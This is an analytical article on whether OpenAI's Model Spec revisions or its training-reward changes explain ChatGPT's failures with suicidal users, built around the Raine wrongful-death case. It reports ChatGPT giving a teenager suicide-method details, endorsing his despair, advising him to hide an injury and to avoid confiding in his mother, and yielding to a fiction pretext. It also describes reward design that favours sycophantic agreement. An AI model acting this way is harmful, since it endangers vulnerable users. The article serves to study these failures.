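# Separating Rule Changes from Training-Reward Changes as Causes of Chatbot Self-Harm Failures

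## How written rules and training rewards each shape a chatbot's replies about self-harm

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation. A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Millions of people discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT every week, according to *ChatGPT*, an article from the German technology publisher Heise. Companies steer their chatbots' replies in two main ways. They write a document, called a specification or spec, that describes how the model should behave; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its own as the Model Spec. They also train the model with a training signal, which consists of scores or comparisons that make some replies more likely than others.

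Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they no longer want to live. In March, the chatbot responds with concern, asks whether the user is in immediate danger and gives the number of a crisis line. In September, it responds to the same message by agreeing that things are unlikely to improve, and doesn't mention help. Between those dates, the company rewrote its written rules on self-harm and also began rewarding the chatbot in training for replies that users had liked. Either change could have made the September reply worse, as could both together or something else. Each change is a confounder for the other, because it happened over the same period and could also explain the result. The question matters outside research too, because the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI and allege that changes to its rules were partly to blame.

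### How a company trains a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This pretraining gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but a settled way of replying to a person in distress comes from later stages. Nobody writes the replies or a procedure that looks them up, and OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) likens the whole process more to training a dog than to ordinary programming.

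The later stages follow a pattern that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example replies, then trained the model to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Training on judgments of which reply is better is called preference training, whether the judges are hired raters, users or other models.

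Rankings are slow to collect, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a numerical score. The difference between two replies' scores is the estimated log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limited how far the chatbot drifted from the imitation-trained model.

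A reward model, not a human, scored the replies in that last stage. Reinforcement learning will produce more of whatever the reward model overvalues, which depends on what the raters were looking for. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about". Raters following the two sets of instructions could rank the same two replies to a suicidal user in opposite orders, and only the ranking made under the first set would have trained the model.

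Companies have since added more reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Following the written rules is thus one of several sources of reward. A company may also reward engagement, measured for instance by how long people talk to the chatbot or how often they return.

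### How a spec reaches the model

A spec affects a model only once some process applies it to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as an interface rather than an implementation, written mainly for human readers. Companies have used four methods to make a model's behavior follow its spec.

The oldest route from written rules to a chatbot's replies runs through human raters. In its 2023 account, OpenAI explained that reviewers rate possible outputs under written guidelines, and that the model generalizes from their ratings to messages nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave the first public spec the same role, as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can distort the rules, however. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards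 for Language Model Safety* that some raters, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The instructions were vague, so the raters relied on their own habits, and a reward model trained on such rankings learns those habits along with the rules. Correcting this often requires relabeling old data or collecting new data.

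Mu and colleagues proposed using an automated grader as a more direct route. They broke a policy into small true-or-false statements about a reply, such as whether it contains judgmental language or acknowledges the user's emotional state. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these estimates feed into the reward during reinforcement learning. When the policy changes, the researchers rewrite the grader's instructions and refit a few weights, so the raters don't have to start again.

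A company can also train the model on the text itself. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier methods used specifications only to generate labels and never showed the model the wording. In the newer method, engineers insert the relevant part of the safety spec into the prompt, have the model reason about it and answer, then delete the inserted text and train on what remains. A reward model with access to the policies scores the later replies. Anthropic uses its spec for Claude, which it calls a constitution, to produce training documents, example conversations, model replies and rankings of replies.

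Researchers still disagree about how much a spec's wording can shape a model this way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different specs and then on identical example conversations, and the models ended up with different values. Their demonstration used preferences about cheese. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested a related method, reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

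The quickest way to change a chatbot's replies is through the system prompt, which is text that the company places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reserved a level of authority for rules that it can send or override through system messages, and gave the user's age as one reason to vary them. Such a change can alter every reply within hours without changing the trained model.

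These routes complicate the contrast between rules and rewards. If raters apply the spec, a new spec changes their rankings, which change the reward model and, through it, the chatbot, so the rule change is also a change in the training signal. One can still separate the content of the rules from the design of the reward, meaning which signals count and how heavily. A company can loosen its rules and keep the same reward design, in which case raters and graders enforce the looser rules as strongly as before. It can also give more weight to what users like while leaving the rules unchanged.

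A written rule can also change without changing the model's behavior. Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers might respond to public pressure by editing the spec and leaving behavior alone. Training also takes time. OpenAI aims to write its spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and says that training may lag behind an update, may accidentally teach something contrary to the text, and cannot cover every situation that real users create. Even a model that gave the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons and fail in new situations. OpenAI's own tests put overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for the later GPT-5 Thinking. The date on a spec is therefore poor evidence of when a chatbot's behavior changed.

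### The reward as a weighted sum

With two signals, the total reward for a reply has a simple form:

*R* = *a* · *P* + *b* · *S*

Here *P* is the preference score, which estimates how much raters or users would like the reply, and *S* is the rule score, which estimates how well the reply complies with the spec. The company chooses the weights *a* and *b*. Mu and colleagues used a version of this equation that gives the score from an ordinary reward model a weight of one and each of the grader's estimates its own weight.

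Suppose the chatbot can answer the suicidal message in two ways. Reply A warmly agrees with the user's despair and scores 0.9 on preference and 0.2 on rules. Reply B expresses concern, asks about immediate danger and gives a crisis line, and it scores 0.5 on preference and 0.9 on rules. (These numbers are invented.) With both weights at 1, A totals 1.1 and B totals 1.4, so training makes B more likely. If the company doubles *a*, the preference weight, A totals 2.0 and B totals 1.9, so training makes A more likely.

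The spec has not changed, and the grader still gives A a score of 0.2. But A leads by 0.4 on preference and B leads by 0.7 on rules, so A ranks higher whenever the preference weight *a* is more than 1.75 times the rule weight *b*. Only the ratio of the weights decides the order, so raising *a* has the same effect on it as lowering *b*. Adding a third signal that favors A dilutes the rule score in much the same way. OpenAI believes roughly this happened with the thumbs-up data in its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025.

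A company can also upset the balance in a subtler way, by replacing the preference model. Mu and colleagues fitted their weights so that the total reward, combined with the particular preference model they planned to use, would rank replies in the order the policy required. If a company changes the preference model but keeps the old weights, that order is no longer guaranteed, even though the rules and weights are the same.

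A reward can also multiply its component scores instead of adding them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is helpfulness times safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. If we treat the preference scores above as helpfulness scores, A gets a reward of 0.18 and B gets 0.45, and doubling every helpfulness score leaves B ahead.

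Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores fully protects only against replies that the safety grader scores at zero. A reply that gently agrees with someone's hopelessness may well get partial credit, so it could still get the higher reward if the company changes what counts as helpful. If such a change lowers B's helpfulness score from 0.5 to 0.1, B's reward is only 0.09, which is less than A's. Yuan and colleagues count support for the user's underlying well-being as a form of helpfulness, which should favor B. But more than half of their test prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, so their results are weak evidence about conversations with suicidal users.

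### Four kinds of failure

"Answers badly" covers several different things, and the two causes need not affect them equally.

Supplying dangerous information is the chatbot failure that rules address most plainly, since a spec can forbid it. The Model Spec of October 2025 gives self-harm instructions as an example of harm that a model causes by doing what the user asks. Any reward for satisfying requests pushes the model toward supplying such information.

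A chatbot may endorse suicidal thoughts without giving any forbidden information, for example by agreeing that the user is a burden to others. This is an extreme case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Rewarding a chatbot for being liked directly encourages this failure, because people often like agreement.

A chatbot that fails to point a user to help breaches its spec only if the spec requires that referral. The rule "do not give instructions" permits a cold refusal. Under a rule like the one Mu and colleagues used, the reply should acknowledge the user's emotional state and still decline to provide methods. This rules out a cold refusal but does not by itself require the reply to mention a crisis line.

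Finally, a chatbot may discourage contact with other people, for example by suggesting that family members would not understand. A training signal based on conversation length could favor this, since a user who calls a friend stops chatting. This inference from incentives would still need to be tested. OpenAI's spec includes a commitment not to optimize for time on the site that does not benefit the user.

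A single failure rate can hide all of this. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters tick one box if a reply "encourages or fails to discourage" violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, so the measure doesn't separate endorsement from omission. If an update made a model give out dangerous information less often but endorse despair more often, the rate could stay the same.

### Four cells, two of them hidden

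The failure rate here is the share of replies that fail on one fixed set of messages from suicidal users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone could train the chatbot on all four combinations of old or new rules and old or new rewards.

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Old rules** | 5% | 12% |
| **New rules** | 8% | 25% |

"New rules, old reward" means that raters and graders apply the new rules, while the reward uses the same signals and weights as before. Any change in the rankings caused by the new rules therefore counts as an effect of the rules. Freezing the old rankings as well would give a smaller estimate of that effect.

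An outsider sees only the 5% from before and the 25% from after. The company never released the other two models and may never have trained them. Those two numbers are consistent with the rules having caused the whole increase, the reward having caused all of it, or any split between them.

Comparing all four cells divides the rise of 20 percentage points into three parts. The new rules alone add 3 points, and the new reward alone adds 7. The remaining 10 points appear only when both changes are present. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction.

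Under the weighted sum, a rule change and a reward change can interact, so that together they alter which reply training favors even though neither would alone. In the earlier example, B scored 0.7 higher on rules and A scored 0.4 higher on preference, so training favored B. If new rules that are more tolerant of agreement cut B's advantage to 0.5, training still favors B. Training also favors B if the old rules stay and the preference weight rises to 1.5, which increases A's advantage to 0.6. With both changes, training favors A, 0.6 to 0.5.

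The 10 shared points can be divided between the two changes by averaging what each adds over the two possible orders. If the rules change first, they add 3 points and the reward then adds 17. If the reward changes first, it adds 7 and the rules then add 13. The averages, called Shapley values, are 8 points for the rules and 12 for the reward, which sum to the full 20. However, splitting the interaction equally is only a convention for dividing credit. The direct way to fill in the hidden cells is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed.

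### Other causes

A two-by-two table oversimplifies the problem because other things change too, such as the length of conversations. Chan notes that extremely long periods of use can weaken a model's safeguards, and ordinary evaluations may miss this. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the system shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, possibly without the user's knowledge. The model could therefore lose a disclosure the user made hours earlier.

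Memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next, is another possible cause. OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. System prompts can also change suddenly. Chan attributes the antisemitic comments that xAI's chatbot Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorized change to its system prompt. The mix of training prompts matters too. Mu and colleagues improved the style of their model's replies about self-harm by training it on more prompts of that type, without changing the rules or the reward.

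Changes in how people use a chatbot can also increase the number of failures. By May 2025 OpenAI had noticed that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before. If the share of conversations that involve suicidal thoughts triples and the model stays the same, the number of bad replies roughly triples too. Counting incidents instead of failures per hundred comparable messages would then make the model seem worse even though it hadn't changed.

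### Why the division matters

In the table, restoring only the old rules lowers the failure rate from 25% to 12%, restoring only the old reward lowers it to 8%, and restoring both returns it to 5%. A company that misreads the cause may spend months rewriting a document that didn't cause the problem. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. A stricter sentence in the spec would have done little unless training gave it more force.

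In a negligence case, whether either change counts as a cause could depend on how its contribution is measured. Under US law, a plaintiff must ordinarily show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Of the 25 failures per hundred replies, 13 (52%) would not have happened without the rule change and 17 (68%) would not have happened without the reward change, provided that neither change also prevented failures. Each change therefore passes the test. If the changes are judged instead by their averaged shares of 8 and 12 points, the figures fall to 32% and 48%, and neither passes. However, a court considers a single conversation rather than a rate, and it may not need to divide the blame if one company made both changes. The kind of fault would still differ, because a loosened rule is a decision that somebody wrote down and approved, whereas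 a badly weighted reward may be an error that testing should have caught.

Later rule changes also do not show whether rules or rewards caused a failure. Gülen (2025), in *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play*, reported that OpenAI updated its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, amid wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT coached teenagers to suicide or failed to respond properly when they discussed it. A company has reason to tighten its rules after such allegations whether the cause was the old rules, the old reward or neither. Chan lists as an open question how liability relates to evidence of spec adherence, meaning how often a model's replies comply with its spec.

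## What OpenAI's written rules said about self-harm in 2022, 2024 and 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and over the following months he told it about his anxiety, his suicidal thoughts and several suicide attempts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, expanded the case with a *First Amended Complaint* that draws on OpenAI's own rulebooks. The Raines now allege that, to increase engagement, OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice before their son died, in May 2024 and February 2025.

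Readers can check much of this argument because OpenAI published its rules and the complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's replies to Adam. If the rules caused those replies, the replies should resemble what the rules called for.

### The three texts

The complaint reproduces the relevant page of the July 2022 guidelines. A copy titled OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* preserves the first Model Spec, dated 8 May 2024. The second alleged weakening came with OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 12 February 2025.

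| | July 2022 guidelines | May 2024 Model Spec | February 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressed to** | Human reviewers | Researchers and data labelers | The model, after an overview for human readers |
| **Forbidden** | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same sentence |
| **Place of that rule** | A list of inappropriate content | Under "Don't provide information hazards" | Its own section, under "Take extra care in risky situations" |
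| **Reply to a forbidden request** | A refusal such as "I can't answer that" | A short refusal that starts to point to help | A refusal with a crisis line and an offer to listen |
| **User discloses suicidal thoughts** | Not covered on the page | Let the user feel heard, encourage support, give crisis resources when applicable | Acknowledge feelings, encourage support when appropriate, avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" |
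| **Leaving the subject** | Not covered on the page | "should not change or quit the conversation" | "should never change or quit the conversation" |

### Whether the 2022 guidelines barred all discussion

Edelson PC reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which would have required ChatGPT to give a flat refusal even to a user who expressed suicidal thoughts. The page itself is narrower, since it lists self-harm as one of seven kinds of content under the heading "What if the user requests inappropriate content?"

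Asking for such content is different from disclosing suicidal thoughts. A user who wants a story that glamorizes suicide is requesting content that promotes it, but a user who writes that they no longer want to be alive has not requested any content. A reply that expresses concern and gives a crisis line does not promote, encourage or depict self-harm. Elsewhere, the guidelines also distinguish discussing a topic from promoting it. Fortune (2023) reported that, if a user asked about genocide, ChatGPT could describe arguments that historical people and movements had made, but could not argue for it in its own voice.

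The wording gives some support to the lawyers' reading. The entry on adult content makes an exception for sex education and wellness, while the entry on self-harm makes none, and "depicts" is a broad verb. Human reviewers also had to apply the guidelines. The instruction begins "you should still take on a task", where "you" means a reviewer and "the Assistant" means the chatbot. A cautious reviewer could have marked a refusal as the best reply to any message that mentioned suicide, which would have taught the model to refuse more often than the guidelines required.

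In February 2023, OpenAI released what it called "a portion of our guidelines", chosen because it dealt with political and controversial topics. This portion shows that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse certain requests, but not what it was supposed to do when someone disclosed suicidal thoughts. Reviewers may have had separate instructions about users in distress, so it is uncertain what rules were in place before the alleged weakening.

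### The May 2024 text

The first Model Spec bans encouraging or enabling self-harm. The ban is a rule, which users and developers cannot override, rather than a default, which they can. "Enable" covers practical help with suicide more clearly than the three verbs used in 2022 did. In the example below the ban, the assistant refuses a request for methods.

The passage that the Raines object to is a default under which the assistant should give users room "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and stay with the subject. In one example of changing the subject, a user says they might kill themselves, and the assistant replies that it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic. The February 2025 version labels that reply a violation.

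*News Alert* (2025), a plaintiff-side summary of the amended complaint, calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm secondary. In OpenAI's text, the ban ranks above staying engaged, and the mental-health default ends with a reference back to the ban.

Edelson PC also calls the two instructions an unresolvable contradiction. They are logically compatible, since an assistant can refuse to discuss methods, express concern and keep talking. But they can be hard to follow together when a user keeps asking for methods, because the assistant has to refuse each time and is not allowed to end the conversation, which would be the simplest way out.

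The May 2024 text changed what counted as a good reply, but it did not relax the ban on harmful content. "I can't answer that" satisfied the 2022 page when a user asked for self-harm content, but under the new default it would be a failure as a reply to a disclosure. Publishing the text also did not reprogram ChatGPT, to use the lawyers' term. OpenAI wrote in the document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documentation already in use for training.

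### The February 2025 text and the "disallowed content" list

By February 2025 OpenAI had given each section of instructions a level of authority. The section "Do not encourage self-harm" has Platform authority, which means developers and users cannot override it. The mental-health passage containing "never change or quit the conversation" has only User authority, so developers and users can explicitly override it, and the self-harm section prevails wherever the two conflict. If two Platform-level principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction".

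OpenAI's 2022 list of inappropriate content included self-harm. The May 2024 text dropped that list and placed the self-harm ban under the rule on information hazards, next to material on chemical and biological weapons. In February 2025 OpenAI created a "disallowed content" heading, put information hazards under it and gave self-harm a separate section elsewhere. According to Edelson PC, the February 2025 version removed suicide and self-harm from the list of "disallowed content" and moved them to a section that only urged caution, but the May 2024 text had no list of disallowed content.

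The move may still have mattered a little. The overview of the February version refers to categories that require "refusal or extra caution", and the new heading seems to put self-harm in the milder group, so a rater who only skimmed the headings might have read it that way. But the section itself kept the ban in the same words and followed it with an example answer that refuses. The section on illicit behavior, which also requires the assistant to refuse, is under the same heading.

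*News Alert* goes further than the complaint, claiming that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to try to prevent "imminent" harm, which left ChatGPT free to discuss methods as long as death was not moments away. This conflates two sections of the rules. The section "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" uses a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a chainsaw as examples. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is in a separate section and applies whether or not the danger is imminent. That section mentions imminent danger only to add that the assistant must then always advise the user to seek immediate help. The plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that the ban survived, and argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

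The lawyers say OpenAI wrote its rules for the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o in haste, and they see another contradiction in them. ChatGPT had to refuse suicide requests, they argue, while assuming the best of users and never asking what they intended. The May 2024 rules do include a default to assume best intentions, but another default encourages clarifying questions. The instruction not to ask about intent appears in the February 2025 version, in the section on illicit behavior, and concerns questions meant to decide whether to refuse. That version's section on best intentions also makes an exception for the limits in "Stay in bounds", the chapter that contains the self-harm ban.

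However, neither version explains what to do when someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts asks for dangerous information and says it is for a story.

The February version added both encouragement to talk and new safeguards. "Should not" became "should never", and the example refusal grew from a line or two into several paragraphs that end with an offer to listen. The revision also included instructions, absent from the May text, to avoid unrealistic reassurance, diagnoses and normalizing harmful behavior.

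OpenAI presented the update as a commitment to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails still in place. The lawyers quote its aim of maximizing users' autonomy but omit the condition "to the extent it is safe and feasible". Neither mental-health passage lists engagement among the reasons for staying in the conversation. But OpenAI could have had that motive without writing it down, so the texts cannot show whether it did.

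### The three-step reading

Edelson PC condenses the February mental-health passage into three steps: acknowledge the user's emotion, provide reassurance and continue the engagement. The lawyers find the same sequence in ChatGPT's replies. Their main example is from 10 April 2025, when Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that nobody around him had quite understood this, told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter.

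The sequence fits this reply and several others, including some from his last night, but the summary leaves out the parts of the passage that the reply violates. "Reassurance" is the lawyers' label for a group of instructions, including one to reinforce the user's "positive behavior". OpenAI's examples of positive behavior are reaching out for help and coping with a difficult situation. ChatGPT used the same warm tone to approve of a plan to die. Because the summary fits both OpenAI's model answer and its opposite, it cannot show that ChatGPT was following the rules.

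The match is also weak evidence because other causes could produce it. Sympathetic people usually acknowledge a feeling, offer comfort and ask another question. A model that had learned to be agreeable from users' ratings could do the same without any rule about mental health.

### Which replies obeyed the rules

A stricter test is whether a careful rater using the published text would pass each reply. Under the February version, the model should follow the version it was trained on, and the complaint does not establish which version that was for Adam's GPT-4o. This hardly matters for the worst replies, because the ban is worded the same way in both versions. The lawyers also selected and shortened the excerpts, so a crisis line missing from a quotation may have been in the full reply.

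Some of the replies come close to following OpenAI's instructions. In December 2024 Adam wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, and described such thoughts as a common way to regain a sense of control. This let him feel heard, as the May 2024 default required, but the excerpt doesn't include the encouragement to seek support that the default also required. The reply also seems to normalize the thought, but OpenAI didn't issue its instruction about normalizing until February 2025.

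The following March, Adam repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was about to kill himself. The lawyers themselves say it responded each time with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. The User-level passage prescribes almost exactly this response and even uses the word "gently". Only the Platform-level section required something firmer, which was advice to seek immediate help. These exchanges are the best evidence for the Raines' theory, because ChatGPT kept talking when OpenAI's published rules said it should.

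Later that month Adam disclosed an overdose. ChatGPT warned him that it could be fatal and suggested medical attention. The lawyers consider this response inadequate, but the rules required little more. In one of the February examples, OpenAI marks an assistant as overstepping for contacting the police on a frightened user's behalf.

ChatGPT's gravest replies to Adam broke OpenAI's written rules. Over several months it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, and on his last night it assessed his preparations. Both breached the ban on enabling self-harm, and the reply of 10 April breached the ban on encouraging it. The February text also required ChatGPT to convey that other people cared and could help. Instead, it advised Adam on hiding an injury from an attempt. When he described a difficult talk with his mother, it told him that it was wise to avoid opening up to her about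 his pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to.

ChatGPT also broke a rule that the Raines do not accuse OpenAI of loosening. The night before their 16-year-old son died, it advised him on taking vodka from his parents without waking them, which seems to violate the section against facilitating illicit behavior. A single breach is weak evidence, but it suggests that ChatGPT's failures were not limited to the mental-health passage. The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted text. The copyright rule and the self-harm ban both have Platform authority, so formal rank cannot explain why ChatGPT followed one and broke the other.

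An exchange from March shows how an unclear rule might contribute to a breach. When Adam asked about methods, ChatGPT first responded with crisis resources, but it gave him the information after he said he was building a character. The instruction to assume best intentions supports accepting such an explanation, and the self-harm section has no clause on fiction to counter it. The February spec as a whole still required a refusal, because the model was supposed to consider the user's history and Adam had already disclosed suicidal behavior. But a rater or a model that gave too much weight to one section could arrive at the reply ChatGPT gave.

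The worst of what ChatGPT told Adam broke OpenAI's rules at the time, so the rule changes cannot fully explain it. Another cause must have contributed, such as weak training on the ban or a reward that favored agreement.

The rules could still have made such replies more likely by prolonging the conversation. Suppose that a model breaks the ban in 1% of its replies to a suicidal user (an invented figure), and that each reply is independent of the others. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A rule against quitting would then increase the harm without making any single reply worse. The increase would be larger if safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, and OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Edelson PC that they can. The causes would interact, because the rule against quitting does this damage only when something else makes the model break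 the ban.

### Refusing or staying in the conversation

Part of the dispute is about what a chatbot should do, regardless of what OpenAI's written rules required. The Raines want OpenAI to restore a firm refusal, but under OpenAI's specs the model should stay in the conversation.

The argument for continuing the conversation after a disclosure is that a refusal may confirm the user's belief that nobody wants to listen, and can end the contact before the user has received a crisis number. Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. A reply of "I can't answer that" would have met the 2022 standard without pointing him to anyone else. The complaint faults ChatGPT for not suggesting a mental health professional in the autumn of 2024, but the 2022 page did not require that either.

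The clinical case for a firmer response comes mainly from an open letter that a group of clinicians published on 17 September 2025. According to Edelson PC, they recommended that ChatGPT immediately answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then directing them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. The February spec's examples of violations include a very similar reply, in which the assistant begins by saying that it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a hotline.

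The clinicians' approach has good reasons behind it. A chatbot cannot visit someone or check on them the next day, and if it is a convincing listener, it may displace the people who can. A fixed message is also easier to train and check, because a grader can verify that a reply contains it, whereas "gently encourage" and "when appropriate" leave a lot to the grader's judgment.

Neither side compares outcomes to support its case. The letter, as quoted, is an expert recommendation, and OpenAI's specs give example replies without clinical studies to support them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) quotes Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, who favors a more protective approach for younger users and wants AI tools balanced with human contact. His view supports caution with a 16-year-old but doesn't settle whether the chatbot should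 end the conversation.

The two positions are also closer than the lawsuit makes them seem. The clinicians' message does much more than refuse, and both it and OpenAI's example answer to a suicidal disclosure give a crisis line. They differ most on what the model should do if the user ignores the number and keeps writing. Staying in the conversation is defensible if the model can go hundreds of messages without encouraging or enabling self-harm, but Adam's conversations suggest that GPT-4o could not. The firmer rule is safer for a model with that weakness, even if a more reliable model would do more good by staying.

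### Later revisions

Another version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated 11 April, the day Adam died, so it came too late to affect his conversations. The 27 October version keeps the February mental-health passage, including "never change or quit the conversation", and leaves it at User level.

By October, however, OpenAI had extended the section on self-harm to cover indirect statements, such as a user's remark that everyone would be better off without them, and ambiguous requests from people who show signs of distress. In one example, a user who has lost their job asks where to buy an ordinary object that could be used for self-harm. The reply that follows the rules expresses concern and suggests a crisis line instead of naming a shop. The extension partly fills the gap left by the instruction to assume best intentions, because the model should now treat distress as a reason to doubt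 an innocent reading. OpenAI also told the model to look for signs of delusion or mania and to affirm a user's feelings without affirming unfounded beliefs.

The October text also contains a section called "Respect real-world ties", which forbids any relationship with the user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. The section has Root authority, the highest level, which OpenAI's own system messages cannot override. ChatGPT's advice that Adam should avoid opening up to his mother would be hard to reconcile with this section.

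OpenAI announced its principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December 2025. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. The announcement lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior among the areas that need extra care, and Adam's question about hiding an injury fits that description. If there is imminent risk, ChatGPT should urge a teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI was also starting to introduce a system that predicts users' ages and applies the teenage safeguards when the prediction is uncertain.

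In March 2026 OpenAI described these principles as an additional layer of rules that users cannot override. In the December announcement, OpenAI promised teenagers stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek help offline. The announcement does not mention bringing back the refusal that the Raines want.

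## Whether the dates of the rule changes match the failures in the Raine case

The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, also argue from timing. They allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT "skyrocketed" after OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If the new rules caused ChatGPT's failures, those failures should have begun or become more frequent once the rules took effect.

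When nobody can run an experiment, investigators often compare dates. They line up rule revisions, model releases and a record of the chatbot's behavior, then check which event each change in behavior follows. If bad replies become more common after a rule revision but not after the model updates on either side of it, the revision is the likelier cause. If they become more common after a model update while the rules stay the same, something in training is likelier. The method requires events far enough apart for their effects to show separately, and replies must be measured the same way throughout.

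### The dated record

The model dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to ChatGPT's models. The events in the last column come from the amended complaint.

| Date | Written rules | Model | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First Model Spec | | |
| 13 May 2024 | | GPT-4o launches | |
| 12 August 2024 | | GPT-4o update | |
| September 2024 | | GPT-4o update (3 September) | Starts using ChatGPT regularly |
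| 20 November 2024 | | GPT-4o update for paying users | |
| December 2024 | | | Tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts |
| January 2025 | | GPT-4o update (29 January) | Receives information about suicide methods |
| 12 February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | | |
| March 2025 | | GPT-4o update (27 March) | Reports suicide attempts, from 22 March |
| 11 April 2025 | New version of the Model Spec | | Dies |
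| 24–25 April 2025 | | GPT-4o update with an added reward from user ratings | |
| 28–29 April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws that update | |

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, which is too short a gap to separate the effects of the two. Even a complete daily record of ChatGPT's replies would cover only five days with the new Spec and the old model.

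The February 2025 revision looks more promising because OpenAI's notes list no GPT-4o update between 29 January and 27 March, so the model apparently stayed the same for about six weeks after the rules changed. But if OpenAI did not retrain GPT-4o in those six weeks, the revision could have affected Adam's conversations only through the system prompt. If it did retrain the model without listing the change, it may have altered the rewards at the same time.

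OpenAI plausibly made changes that its release notes don't list. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update and that its release notes lacked information about the changes. It also counted five major updates since GPT-4o's launch, while the notes contain six entries for that period. Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes for the 27 March update amounted to a single tweet.

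### What the usage figures measure

The lawyers' figures for Adam's use come in different units and start in different months.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | "A few dozen" in January | More than 300 by April |
| Messages Adam sent in a single day | None | Over 300 in his final weeks |
| Messages per day, counting both sides | None | Over 650 eventually |
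| Hours per day | Under one in December | 3.7 on average by March |
| Messages flagged for self-harm per week | 2–3 in December | Over 20 by April |

The figures of 300 and 650 probably agree, since a little over 300 messages from Adam, each with a reply, would total more than 600. It is less clear whether 300 was typical, because one passage of the complaint gives it as a daily rate and another as the number for a single day.

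None of the measures has a figure for the weeks just before and just after 12 February. The figures for hours and flagged messages both start in December, about two months before the revision, so the increase that the lawyers attribute to the new rules includes any growth that came before them.

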